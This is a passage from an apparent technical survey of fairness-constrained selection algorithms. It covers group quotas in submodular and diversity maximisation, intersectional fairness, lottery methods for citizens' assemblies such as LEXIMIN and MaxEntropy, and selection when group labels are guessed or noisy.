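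The random choice of paths protects individual groups. A simple greedy method would meet at least half of the lower bounds in total, but the same groups could miss out every time. But an average guarantee is still weak for a small group if the employer draws up only one list. If C has a lower bound of one and ε is 0.2, C may get no interviews in a fifth of runs. Mahabadi and colleagues prove that when the lower bounds add up to a large number, the total violation is very unlikely to be much larger than expected, but this result gives no such assurance to a single group with a bound of one.

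### Three experiments

Mahabadi and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks, each with a second rule that capped other categories.

| Task | Pool | Second rule | Group limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose users whose contacts cover as many people as possible | 582,289 users of the social network Pokec | Caps on four body-mass categories | Seven age groups, each between 90% and 150% of its proportional share |
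| Choose representative calls for a quality check | 4,521 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank | Caps on five bands of account balance | Six age groups, each between 10% of the places plus two and 40% of the places |
| Recommend films to a user | 3,900 films with about a million ratings | Caps on nine decades of release | 18 genres, each between 80% and 140% of its proportional share |

The selections had roughly 10 to 200 members for the social network and the films, and 30 to 60 for the phone calls. The researchers ran the algorithm with ε at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and repeated every randomised method 40 times. They compared the algorithm with four alternatives: random selection, the earlier algorithm that may halve the lower bounds, a method that ignores the lower bounds, and a method that meets the lower bounds first and then adds members to increase the value.

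On the social network and the films, all three settings of ε produced more valuable selections than every alternative except the method that ignores the lower bounds. With ε at 0.2 or 0.5, the algorithm achieved higher value and lower total violation than the halving algorithm. The method that starts by meeting all the lower bounds had no violations but relatively low value. Raising ε smoothly increased both value and violations. The values were far above the guarantees in the table for ε.

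The phone-call task was an exception, since the halving algorithm generally did better there. The minimums were also tightest in that task. With 30 places, a minimum of five for each of the six groups fixes how many places every group gets, and with 60 places the minimums still take up 48. In the other two tasks, rounding down reduced many of the minimums to zero for the shortest lists. With ten films to choose, a genre had a minimum of one only if it made up at least an eighth of the pool.

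The main reason for choosing paths at random was to protect individual groups, but the experiments measured the total violation across all groups, so they don't show how often a particular group had nobody selected. They also didn't include the algorithm that meets the limits on average, which the researchers considered too slow to use in practice.

### A better guarantee and its limits

*Submodular Maximization over Bipartite Perfect Matchings and Matroid Intersection Bases* (Chekuri, Rohwedder and colleagues, 2026) improves the guarantee for any fixed number of groups. Its algorithm gives each group at least (1 − ε)ℓ members in every run, instead of on average. It also guarantees nearly half the value of the best selection that meets all the limits, however small ε is. The algorithm starts from a selection that meets the rules and makes small swaps that raise the value, letting the selection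 shrink if the gain is large enough.

Because places can't be split, the lower bounds often hold exactly. With ε at 0.1, a group with a minimum of nine must get at least 8.1 places, and so gets at least nine. The employer who wants 6/3/1 would therefore get exactly that. The algorithm is fast only in the theoretical sense, and only when the number of groups and ε are fixed.

Perfect matching is harder because the number of groups grows with the pool. If the limits must hold exactly, Chekuri and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees a fraction of the best value on the order of 1/log n, where n is the number of applicants. Its running time grows slightly faster than any fixed power of n. They also prove that, under two standard but unproven assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no algorithm with such a running time can do much better.

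This result also answers a question Jan Vondrák asked in 2013, whether every problem that is easy to approximate with an additive objective is also easy to approximate, up to a constant factor, with a monotone submodular one. El Halabi and colleagues pointed out that perfect matching could be a counterexample. Vondrák and other researchers proved that it is one under the same two assumptions.

### Choosing people who differ from one another

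An employer may want ten people whose experience is as varied as possible. One way to measure this, called max-min diversity, is to define a distance between every two applicants and score a selection by the distance between its closest pair. Adding someone can lower this score but never raise it, so the objective isn't monotone and the methods for covering skills don't apply.

*Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* contrasts this kind of variety with group representation, using Nobel laureates and their ages when they won. Four men aged 25, 49, 72 and 97 are at least 23 years apart. Two men and two women who were all 51 represent both sexes equally but have no variety in age. Two men aged 25 and 97 and two women aged 48 and 70 represent both sexes equally and are at least 22 years apart.

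Maximising the sum of all the distances, rather than the distance between the closest pair (max-min diversity), tends to favour extremes. When the same researchers chose 14 of 30 candidate sites for bicycle stations in central Boston, maximising the sum put the stations on the outskirts, while max-min diversity spread them across the area.

Without group limits, a simple method guarantees that the smallest distance between any two selected people is at least half the best possible. It starts with anyone and repeatedly adds the person farthest from everyone already selected. To see why, suppose the best selection of ten people has a smallest distance of D, and each of the ten is the centre of a circle of radius D/2. The circles don't overlap, so while the method has selected fewer than ten people, at least one circle contains none of them. The person at its centre is at least D/2 from everyone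 selected so far, so the person the method adds next is too. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than half unless P equals NP.

This method can fail badly when the selection must include an exact number from each group. Suppose the employer wants one man and one woman of very different ages, and the pool contains two men, aged 30 and 70, and one woman, aged 31. If the software starts with the younger man, it must then add the woman, and the gap is one year. Choosing the older man instead would give the best gap, 39 years.

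Algorithms for this problem usually guarantee a result within some factor of the best possible. A factor of four means the smallest distance is at least a quarter of the best possible. The first general algorithm, in *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, had a factor of 3m − 1 for m groups. In 2022 Raghavendra Addanki and others reduced it to m + 1 for any fixed number of groups. In *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search*, Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues (2026) reduced it to four for any fixed number of groups, and to two, the best possible factor, for two groups.

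| Number of groups | Factor in the first paper | Factor from 2022 | Factor from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (special method) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 29 | 11 | 4 |

The new result is no better than the previous one for three groups, as in the interview pool, but its advantage grows with the number of groups. The older algorithms sort people into clusters and take at most one person from each. To leave enough clusters for every group's quota, they may have to put chains of neighbours into one cluster, and these chains can get longer with more groups.

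Ansari and colleagues fill the group quotas first and then improve the distances. They assume a value μ for the largest achievable minimum distance between any two selected people. Since μ must equal the distance between some two people in the pool, the algorithm can try every possibility. Within each group, it repeatedly selects the person farthest from those already selected in that group until the quota is full. Selected members of the same group are then at least μ/2 apart, but two from different groups may still be very close.

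The software next looks for a selected person with a neighbour from another group less than μ/4 away. It removes that person, brings in a small set of newcomers, and removes anyone who is too close to them. The newcomers must be far enough apart, and each group must gain at least as many people as it loses. If a group gains more, the software removes the surplus. Each repair reduces the number of people with close neighbours without creating new cases. After at most k repairs, no two selected people are less than μ/4 apart, and every group still has its exact number.

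The difficult step is proving that a suitable set of newcomers always exists. The best selection would work, because its members are at least μ apart and nobody can be within μ/2 of two of them. But trying every set of that size would take too long. Ansari and colleagues prove that some set of at most (2m + 1)^m − 1 newcomers is always enough. This number depends only on the number of groups, so in theory checking all such sets is fast. With three groups, however, it is 342, more than three times the size of the interview pool. For two groups, they avoid this search by building the repair directly, and this method achieves the optimal factor of two.

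For a pool of 100 applicants, the employer can find the best selection exactly instead of approximating it. Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2023) give a method in *Max-Min Diversification with Fairness Constraints* that allows a range for each group instead of a fixed number. They choose a distance, link every pair of people closer than that, and use a standard optimisation program to look for k people who meet the group limits and have no links between them. If such a selection exists, they try a larger distance, and if not, a smaller one.

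In their tests, this took a reasonable time on pools of about 1,000. For pools of millions, Wang and colleagues first keep only a few widely spaced people from each group, then solve the smaller problem exactly. This guarantees that the smallest distance between any two people selected is almost a fifth of the best possible, or more.

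## What changes when people belong to several groups?

So far, every applicant has belonged to exactly one group, A, B or C. Real applicants also have a sex and an age, and a selection can meet the limits on each while leaving out everyone with a particular combination of the two.

Suppose a committee has four places. Two must go to women and two to men. Two must also go to Black candidates and two to white candidates. A committee of two white women and two Black men meets all these limits but has no Black women. Two Black women and two white men would also be allowed, as would one person from each of the four combinations of race and gender.

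Celis and colleagues give an example of such an election, with eight candidates, two of each kind, and 200 voters who rank them all. Each voter gives a committee seven points if it includes their first choice, six if their favourite member is their second choice, and so on. Without limits, four men win with 1,400 points. With the limits, they present a committee of one person of each kind, which scores 1,300 points, as optimal and call it fair in both gender and ethnicity. But a committee of the two white women and the two Black men also scores 1,300, so an algorithm could equally return that one.

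### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a program accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the program accepts half of each sex and half of each race. It satisfies statistical parity for race and for sex, yet it rejects every Black woman. Such gaps can arise without anyone intending them, and Kearns and colleagues found similar ones when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

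The same thing can happen in the interview pool. Suppose half the applicants in each group are women, and the employer wants a 6/3/1 selection with five women and five men. It could meet both targets by interviewing five women and one man from A, three men from B and one man from C. The twenty women in B and C, a fifth of all applicants, would get no interviews.

The obvious remedy is to set limits for intersections, such as women in group C. Two sexes and three groups make six intersections. In proportion to the pool, the women of A deserve three of the ten places, those of B one and a half, and those of C half a place, and the same goes for the men. Rounding down gives the women of C a minimum of zero, which protects nobody. A minimum of one for every intersection would guarantee them an interview, but C would then get at least two places, twice its share of the applicants. With three age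 bands as well, there are 18 intersections for ten places, so at least eight must go without. (The effect of such limits on quality is a matter for a later section.)

Selecting more people only postpones the problem, because each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a compromise that sets limits for a few combinations, such as gender and race together, and limits other attributes, such as income, separately. The employer then has to decide which combinations matter most.

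Kearns and colleagues instead consider a huge number of subgroups but give small ones less weight. They multiply a subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a tolerance. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.125. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and is never accepted would score only 0.005. Some discount is necessary because nobody can estimate an acceptance rate reliably from a handful of people, but it gives the smallest intersections the least protection.

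Each subgroup must also be definable by a fairly simple rule. Otherwise, anyone could call an imperfect program unfair to the "group" of people it misjudged.

With many attributes, even finding a mistreated subgroup is difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding one is essentially the same task as learning to predict the program's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If a rule such as "Black women are rejected" predicts the decisions better than guessing, it also identifies a subgroup that the program treats differently. Such learning is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary methods often succeed, and Kearns and colleagues used them on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. An employer with ten places and two or three attributes can check by counting the people selected from each subgroup.

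### Two groups per person

If limits apply only to combinations of sex and ethnicity, each person belongs to exactly one group, so the greedy method works as before. Separate limits on sex and on ethnicity put each person in two groups. The greedy method can then get stuck, as it did with the two offices, and the simple checks are no longer enough to show whether a permitted selection exists. Suppose everyone in B and C were a man. A selection could meet either the 4/4/2 limits or the limits of five women and five men, but not both, because the 4/4/2 limits require six people from B and C, who would all be men.

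A computer can still find the best selection quickly if no applicant belongs to more than two groups and a selection's value is the sum of its applicants' scores. We can draw each group as a dot and each applicant as a line joining the dots for their two groups. The employer then needs the ten lines with the highest total score that keep the number of lines at each dot within that group's limits.

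Celis and colleagues turn this into a problem with exact numbers by adding dummy lines with zero value. If a group has a minimum of three and a maximum of five, they require exactly five lines at its dot and provide only two dummies, so at least three of the five must be real applicants. Mathematicians call the result a weighted perfect b-matching problem and have long had fast algorithms for it. The same method shows whether any permitted selection exists.

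### Three or more groups per person

If the employer also sets limits for age, each applicant belongs to three groups. Even deciding whether any selection meets all the limits is then NP-hard in general. Celis and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for deciding it would also quickly solve problems known to be hard.

For example, suppose a conference organiser has a list of possible sessions, each needing a particular speaker, room and hour, and wants to schedule 20 of them without using any speaker, room or hour twice. This becomes a selection problem if each possible session is an applicant who belongs to three groups, one each for its speaker, room and hour, and every group has an upper bound of one. A permitted selection of 20 applicants exists exactly when 20 sessions fit together, so a fast method for deciding whether such a selection exists would also quickly decide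 whether the organiser can schedule 20 sessions.

The problem is just as hard with only lower bounds. For example, a building might have three corridors meeting at every junction and need a security camera at one end or the other of each corridor. Each junction represents an applicant, and each corridor represents a group made up of the two applicants at its ends, with a lower bound of one. Twenty cameras are enough exactly when some selection of 20 applicants meets every lower bound.

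Both constructions use many tiny groups, whereas an employer usually has a few large ones. Celis and colleagues show that the problem is easy again if the number of groups is fixed. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and two age bands make twelve kinds of applicant. There are 352,716 ways to divide ten places among twelve kinds, and a computer can quickly check them all, filling the places for each kind with its highest scorers. But the number of ways grows very quickly with more attributes and more places. Celis and colleagues mention the parliament of New Zealand as a case with three attributes, because it has to represent parties, special interest groups and Māori.

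### How much room the limits need

The limits are often easy to satisfy if they allow small deviations from each group's share of the pool. The earlier result by Celis and colleagues, that a large random selection will probably keep these deviations within a set tolerance, also holds when groups overlap. For two sexes, three ethnic groups and a tolerance of five percentage points, their proof applies when there are at least about 1,930 places.

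Drawing at random until a selection meets every limit can work in practice with only 100 places. Suppose a large pool is half women and 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, with the same share of women in each of A, B and C. Women, men, A, B and C must each get a share of the places within five percentage points of their share of the pool. A random draw meets all five limits a little under half the time, so repeated drawing will usually produce a permitted selection within a few attempts. With only ten places, five points is half a place, so the selection must match the pool's proportions exactly.

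If an employer sets only minimums, a permitted selection exists however the groups overlap, provided that the minimums add up to no more than the number of places and every group has enough members to meet its minimum. A person who counts towards two minimums leaves a place free for someone else.

Allowing slack in the limits helps less when they are based on another population's shares instead of the pool's. If graduates make up 70% of the pool but the limits allow them only 35% to 45% of the places, a random draw will almost never meet the limits.

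When a permitted selection exists, another algorithm by Celis and colleagues finds a selection with nearly the best total score, but that selection may violate the limits. As with the similar method in the last section, the algorithm's guarantee is of little use when the bounds are small.

In *Logarithmic Approximations for Fair k-Set Selection*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2025) avoid impossible limits by having the algorithm look for the lowest cap that all groups can meet at once. In one example, a government must choose sites for a number of recycling stations that nobody wants nearby. Each resident corresponds to a group, made up of the possible sites near that person's home, and the aim is to minimize the largest number of stations near any one resident. This problem is NP-hard even if no resident has more than three possible sites nearby and no site is near more than three residents. It is easy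 if both of those maximums are two.

Their algorithm first solves a version in which the government can build fractions of stations. It then treats each fraction as a probability, multiplies it by a constant times log n / log log n, where n measures the size of the problem, and draws the sites at random. With high probability, the worst-off resident has no more than that multiple of the lowest possible number of stations. The multiple grows slowly, but in the simplest version it is already about 36 when n is 1,000. Another version gives a guarantee that depends only on the logarithm of the largest number of connections that any resident or site has.

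This helps only with upper bounds. If residents wanted the stations, the government might try to maximize the smallest number of stations near any resident. Li and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best result unless P equals NP, because even determining whether everyone can have one station nearby is NP-hard. So when groups overlap, guaranteeing a minimum can be harder than enforcing a maximum.

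### Meeting the limits on average

A lottery can satisfy, on average, limits that no single selection can. Tang, Yuan and Mensah-Boateng (2023), in *Achieving Long-term Fairness in Submodular Maximization through Randomization*, consider two groups of sellers and a web page with room for one product. Any single choice leaves one group out, but a coin toss gives each group half a place on average. Their algorithm sets the probability of each selection so that the average number from each group is within its bounds. The groups can overlap in any way, and the average value is at least 63% of the best that any lottery within those bounds can achieve.

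Tang and Yuan (2023), in *Beyond Submodularity*, generalise the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm gives every member of a group a bonus, which can differ from group to group.
2. It looks for the most valuable selection with these bonuses, ignoring the group limits.
3. It adjusts the bonuses and repeats, keeping the selections it finds.
4. It works out how often to draw each of these selections so that every group reaches its minimum on average.

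An extension of the algorithm also handles maximums. When a selection's value is the sum of its applicants' scores, step 2 takes the ten highest adjusted scores, even if each applicant belongs to twenty groups. The limits only have to hold on average, so the algorithm avoids the hard problem of finding a single selection that meets them all. The fixed bonus in the first section could be too small to have any effect, but this algorithm can raise a bonus until the average meets the limit.

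The drawback is that a group may get no places in the actual draw. In the four-place election, a coin toss could select either two white women and two Black men or two Black women and two white men. Black women would have one place on average, the same as if the committee always had one person from each of these four groups, but half the time they would have none.

For a website that makes a new selection for every visitor, this hardly matters. If a group gets either two places or none, with equal probability, then over 100 selections it will usually get between 80 and 120 places. An employer that draws up one list, or a country that appoints one commission, makes only one draw, so luck has no chance to even out. Nobody can check that draw by counting, because a fair lottery can also produce a list without anyone from group C. Citizens' assemblies avoid both problems, for the groups the limits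 cover, by using a lottery over selections that all meet the limits.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who discuss a public question and make recommendations. Two in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen people, and usually 2% to 5% of them volunteer. This pool of volunteers tends to include too many people from some groups, such as graduates. The organisers therefore set quotas for sex, age, education and other attributes, close to each group's share of the population, and draw a panel that meets all the quotas.

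The aim here is to give every volunteer the same chance of a place, as far as the quotas allow, rather than to maximise scores. Perfect equality is rarely possible. If the 100 people in the interview pool volunteered for an assembly of ten that needed five members from A, three from B and two from C, each volunteer from A would have an 8.3% chance of a place, each from B 10% and each from C 20%. When quotas cover several attributes, a person's chance depends on their whole combination of characteristics.

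Older algorithms filled the places one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. They managed the difficult task of finding a valid panel, but *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that they did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of being chosen. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that controls these chances directly by making the lowest as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

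The number of valid panels is usually far too large to list, but a lottery over a small number of them is enough. A lottery matters to the volunteers only through one number each, their chance of a place, and a theorem in geometry implies that there need never be more panels in the lottery than volunteers in the pool. LEXIMIN builds up such a collection:

1. It finds the fairest odds for drawing one of the panels collected so far.
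2. It searches for a valid panel that would improve the chances most if added, such as one with several people who are rarely on the others.
3. It adds this panel and works out the odds again, until no other panel would help.
4. It draws one panel with the final odds.

The search in step 2 is the NP-hard problem described earlier, because every volunteer belongs to four to eight groups with quotas. Standard optimisation software still solved it for all ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues examined. The largest case took 67 minutes on a laptop, and most took under two minutes.

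The comparison was with LEGACY, the algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies. The table shows four of the ten panels.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | At most 0.03% | 4.7% |
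| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

On nine of the ten panels, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The exception was the MASS LBP panel, whose quotas were mild. On the median panel, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone, so switching to LEXIMIN raised their chances.

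The people LEGACY rarely selected tended to have many characteristics that were too common among the volunteers. Such people volunteer more often, but not by enough to offset the lowest chances of selection. On the median panel, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, and with response rates of 2% to 5%, nobody can be 100 times as likely to volunteer as the average person.

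Giving individuals equal chances of selection does not by itself protect intersections of groups, such as young women. For the assembly with the largest pool of volunteers, Flanigan and colleagues found that LEXIMIN represented groups defined by two characteristics about as accurately as LEGACY did.

Organisers adopted LEXIMIN quickly. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used it for more than 40 panels. Anyone can run it on a free website, Panelot. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted LEXIMIN's odds into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Beforehand, each volunteer could look up how many of these panels included them. The organisers then drew three digits live from lottery machines to choose one.

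### Improvements since 2021

LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, which makes it vulnerable to volunteers who lie about themselves. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024), a volunteer who guesses which characteristics the panel needs most, and claims to have them, can push their own chance up to 100%. Minimising the highest chance prevents this but leaves many people with no chance at all. A later algorithm, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both extremes.

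Other researchers have worked on the steps before and after the draw. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies which towns should receive the invitations, using data from a German assembly on nutrition. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) study how to choose substitutes for members who drop out.

The newest algorithm addresses the problem that LEXIMIN can leave out people who share a combination of groups more often than necessary. Suppose the eight candidates for the four-place committee are volunteers for an assembly with the same limits. LEXIMIN could use just two panels, one with the white women and the Black men, and the other with the Black women and the white men. Choosing between them by coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance, which is perfectly fair by LEXIMIN's standard, but it leaves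 out Black women half the time. There are 18 valid panels, and 16 of them have one person of each kind. Drawing one of the 18 at random also gives everyone a 50% chance, but leaves out Black women in only one draw in 18 on average.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, make this kind of draw practical for real assemblies. Their algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability. Organisers can explain it simply: draw the right number of volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again if the panel breaks any of them. Doing this literally would take hopelessly long, so the algorithm goes through the volunteers one by one. For each person, it counts how many valid panels are still possible with them and how many without them, and includes them with the matching probability. In the small example, nine of the 18 panels include the first volunteer,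 so that person gets in with a probability of one half.

A basic version of this count would need around 3 × 10²⁹ steps even for a fairly small assembly. De Azevedo and Gölz reduce the number of steps by grouping people with identical characteristics and by abandoning partial panels that can no longer meet the quotas. If the count is still too large, the algorithm uses only some of the quotas and discards any draw that breaks the others. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases, and the other eight had unusually many quotas.

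MaxEntropy's panels tended to be more diverse at the intersections of groups than those from LEXIMIN and similar algorithms. When the researchers removed all the quotas for one attribute, such as age, MaxEntropy was also more likely to satisfy them by chance. Volunteers' chances of selection were less equal than with LEXIMIN, but more equal than with LEGACY. A second version, FairMaxEntropy, lets organisers specify each volunteer's chance, for example by copying LEXIMIN's, and then makes the draw as random as those chances permit. De Azevedo and Gölz are adding MaxEntropy to Panelot.

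## What if group membership is unknown or recorded wrongly?

Every method so far depends on counting the members of each group in a selection, which is impossible if nobody knows who belongs to which group. Many people decline to state their ethnicity, and it can be missing or wrong in hospital records. Some countries restrict asking about it. France, for example, prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data, according to Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026). Most US states do not ask people for their race when they register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), and a US proposal to end employers' demographic reports (covered in the section on the law) would remove another source. Photographs on the internet usually have no record of the sex or race of the people in them.

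(Scores can be wrong too, but that is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

### Guessing from names, addresses and faces

The standard American method for guessing a person's race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with each group's share of residents in the person's neighbourhood and adjusts it for how common the person's surname is in each group. Suppose group B makes up 30% of a neighbourhood, and a surname is three times as common in B as among everyone else. Among residents with that surname, the ratio of B members to others is then 30 × 3 to 70, or 90 to 70, so each has a 56% chance of belonging to B.

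This calculation assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. The method also tends to misclassify minority residents of wealthy neighbourhoods as white. Dasanaike tested it on 10,000 Florida voters who had stated their race, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. BISG correctly classified 87% of the white voters but only 49% of the Black voters. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, which was also given first names, correctly classified 88% of the white voters and 82% of the Black voters.

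The US census publishes the racial mix only of fairly common surnames, which cover about 90% of voters. For other surnames, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) predicts race from similar names. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) doesn't use the census surname table. It combines lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, with data on where the groups live. The lists alone would mislead; for example, "Lee" is on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black.

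With images, one program finds the face and another estimates how likely it is to be a man's or a woman's.

### When a limit applies to guessed labels

Suppose the employer with 100 applicants is concerned only with group B, which has 30 members, and treats the other 70 as one group. Its labels are right 80% of the time in both groups, and the errors are unrelated to scores. Then 24 members of B are correctly labelled B, and 14 of the other applicants are labelled B by mistake. So 38 applicants are labelled B, and 24 of them, or 63%, belong to B. Of the 62 labelled otherwise, six, or about 10%, belong to B.

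The employer wants B to have three of the ten places and therefore selects exactly three people labelled B. If B's scores are much like everyone else's, the average number of B's members in the selection is

3 × 0.63 + 7 × 0.10 ≈ 2.6,

not three. Nearly half the time, the selection contains two or fewer.

In this case the employer would have done better with no limit. Selecting by score alone would take an average of 3.8 people labelled B, and three real members of B. Fixing the number of people labelled B at three removes some of the people the employer wanted to include. A minimum of three, without a maximum, would do less harm because it would not change a selection with four people labelled B.

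Employers usually want limits because one group's scores are lower, and in that case the labels are an even worse guide to who belongs to it. Suppose only one in ten of the strongest applicants belongs to B. Among 100 of these applicants, 8 of the 10 members of B are labelled B, and so are 18 of the other 90. A place reserved for someone labelled B goes to a member of B only 31% of the time. A small group like C, with a tenth of the applicants, has the same problem even if its scores are no lower.

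*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) deals with classifiers, programs that decide about one person at a time. It shows that if a rule about selection rates holds for the people labelled B, it can be violated for the real group B by at most the statistical distance between the two populations. In the employer's pool that distance could be as much as 37 percentage points, because 37% of the people labelled B are not in B. A guarantee that loose is useless when the overall selection rate is 10%.

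### Adding up probabilities

Anay Mehrotra and Elisa Celis replace labels with probabilities in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*. Write q_i for the probability that person i belongs to a given group, based on everything the employer can see, including the person's score. The expected number of group members in a selection S is the sum of these probabilities. The software looks for the k people with the highest total score who satisfy

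ℓ − δk ≤ Σ q_i ≤ u + δk for every group,

where the sum covers the people in S and δ is a small tolerance.

Even with two groups, it is NP-hard to determine whether any selection satisfies these conditions. The software would have to find people whose probabilities add up to the right amount, which is like finding coins in a jar that make an exact sum. Mehrotra and Celis therefore relax the problem:

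1. The software may select fractions of people. This turns the task into a linear programme, which standard methods solve quickly.
2. It picks an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. With p groups, such a solution splits at most p people.
3. It rounds every fraction up to a whole person.

Suppose that everyone in the employer's pool with the same label has the same probability of belonging to B, and that the tolerance is zero. To select exactly three members of B on average, the employer must take 3.8 people labelled B and 6.2 others. The programme takes the three best people labelled B and 0.8 of the fourth, and the six best of the others and 0.2 of the seventh. Rounding both fractions up gives eleven people, so an employer with only ten places has to drop someone.

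Mehrotra and Celis prove that, with probability at least

1 − 4p·exp(−δ²k/3),

the total score is at least as high as that of the best selection an employer could make if it knew everyone's group. With the same probability, the list has at most p people too many, and misses no bound by more than p + 2δk places. The proof relies on errors cancelling out. If each person's membership is independent of everyone else's, the real number of group members in a large selection rarely strays far from the expected number.

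The guarantee is too loose to be useful for an interview list. With two groups and 95% certainty, it allows a miss of about 80 places out of 100, or 250 out of 1,000, and it sets no limit for a list of ten. Actual misses should be much smaller. If the employer had 100 places and labels of the same quality, the number of people from B would be within about eight of its expected value 95% of the time.

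### Experiments with invented and real data

Mehrotra and Celis compared their method with selection by score alone and with algorithms that treat each person's most likely group as certain. They measured fairness on a scale where 1 means every group has its target share. With two groups and a target of half the places each, fairness is 1 minus the difference between the groups' shares.

| Experiment | Score alone | Limits on most likely group | Limits on probabilities |
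|---|---|---|---|
| Invented candidates, with more label errors for the minority | 0.81 | Below 0.70 | Above 0.92 |
| Invented job applicants, with race labels that are pure chance | 0.74 | 0.82–0.87 | Above 0.94 |
| Surnames from the US census | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Google Images results | 0.48 | Below 0.79 | 0.86 |

The first experiment reproduced the harm in the employer's example. It had 500 candidates for 100 places, and the aim was to give half the places to a minority that made up 40% of the pool. Scores were similar in both groups, but about 40% of the people labelled as minority members were not. Because so many people were mislabelled this way, selecting by score alone chose more than 60 people with the minority label, about 40 of whom actually belonged to the minority. Enforcing the limit on labels reduced the number chosen with that label to 50 and left the minority with only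 about a third of the places.

In the second experiment, Black applicants had unfairly low scores, and Mehrotra and Celis changed race labels at random at increasing rates. They also tried a simpler version of their method, which gives everyone with the same label the same probability of being Black, whatever their score. As the labels got worse, the simpler version's fairness fell towards that of selection by score alone. High scorers labelled as Black were less likely to be Black than low scorers with the same label, which the simpler version did not take into account.

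For the third, the researchers drew 1,000 surnames in proportion to their frequency, gave each person a race at random according to the surname's racial mix, and used family incomes typical of that race as scores. The goal was equal shares for four racial groups. The probabilities for each surname were exactly right because the researchers had used them to assign race, but no real employer has exact probabilities.

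The image experiment is a harder test. It used search results for 41 occupations in which at least 80% of the pictures showed the same gender, and aimed for half the selected images to go against the stereotype. The researchers had adjusted the gender program's probabilities using all 96 occupations in the dataset, so the probabilities were probably inaccurate for these 41. Selecting images with them still gave the fairest results, which suggests that imperfect probabilities can be useful.

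### Rankings and more recent work

In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) extend the method to rankings, where the limits apply at every point in the list. They also prove that no method can do much better. If everyone is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the first two places will go to members of the same group half the time, however the algorithm orders the list. The unavoidable excess over a group's limit in the first k places shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so it is around 32% of the limit in the first ten places and 10% in the first hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their tests, the method's best fairness was 2–10% higher than that of the alternatives. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) studies how to train a model that ranks equally accurately within and between groups when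 the group labels contain errors.

When an employer is unsure of someone's group, leaving the label blank may be better than guessing. *FairSplit* (2026) tests this for a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training produced a gap of 52.8 between the groups' outcomes. A fairer training method reduced the gap to 28.0 when 30% of the photographs had no group label, but left it at 53.1 when each label had a 30% chance of being wrong. This is only indirect evidence about selection, where a person with a blank label still has to count towards the limits somehow.

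### Objections to guessing

Guessing a person's group can wrong them even when the guess is correct. If someone chooses to leave the ethnicity question blank, an employer that infers the answer from their name and address overrides that choice. Dasanaike presents language models as a way around barriers such as legal bans on collecting ethnic data. Supporters of those bans could fairly object that an inferred record can do the same harm as a collected one. Dasanaike also raises a privacy concern about an alternative that requires photographs of people's faces. The available categories can also be wrong, since many commercial programs label every face as male or female.

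Selecting by probability also treats members of the same group differently. Suppose two members of B have the same score, but only one has a surname typical of B. That person might count as 0.9 of a person towards B's minimum and the other as 0.2, so the algorithm would select the one with the typical surname first. Yet the other also belongs to B, and may face the same discrimination once an interviewer meets them. In the experiment with invented job applicants, a low score raised the estimated probability that someone was Black. This made the totals fairer, but most employers would be reluctant to explain it to an applicant.

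These objections have less force when the guesses serve only to measure unfairness and never affect who gets a place.

### Asking people or measuring totals

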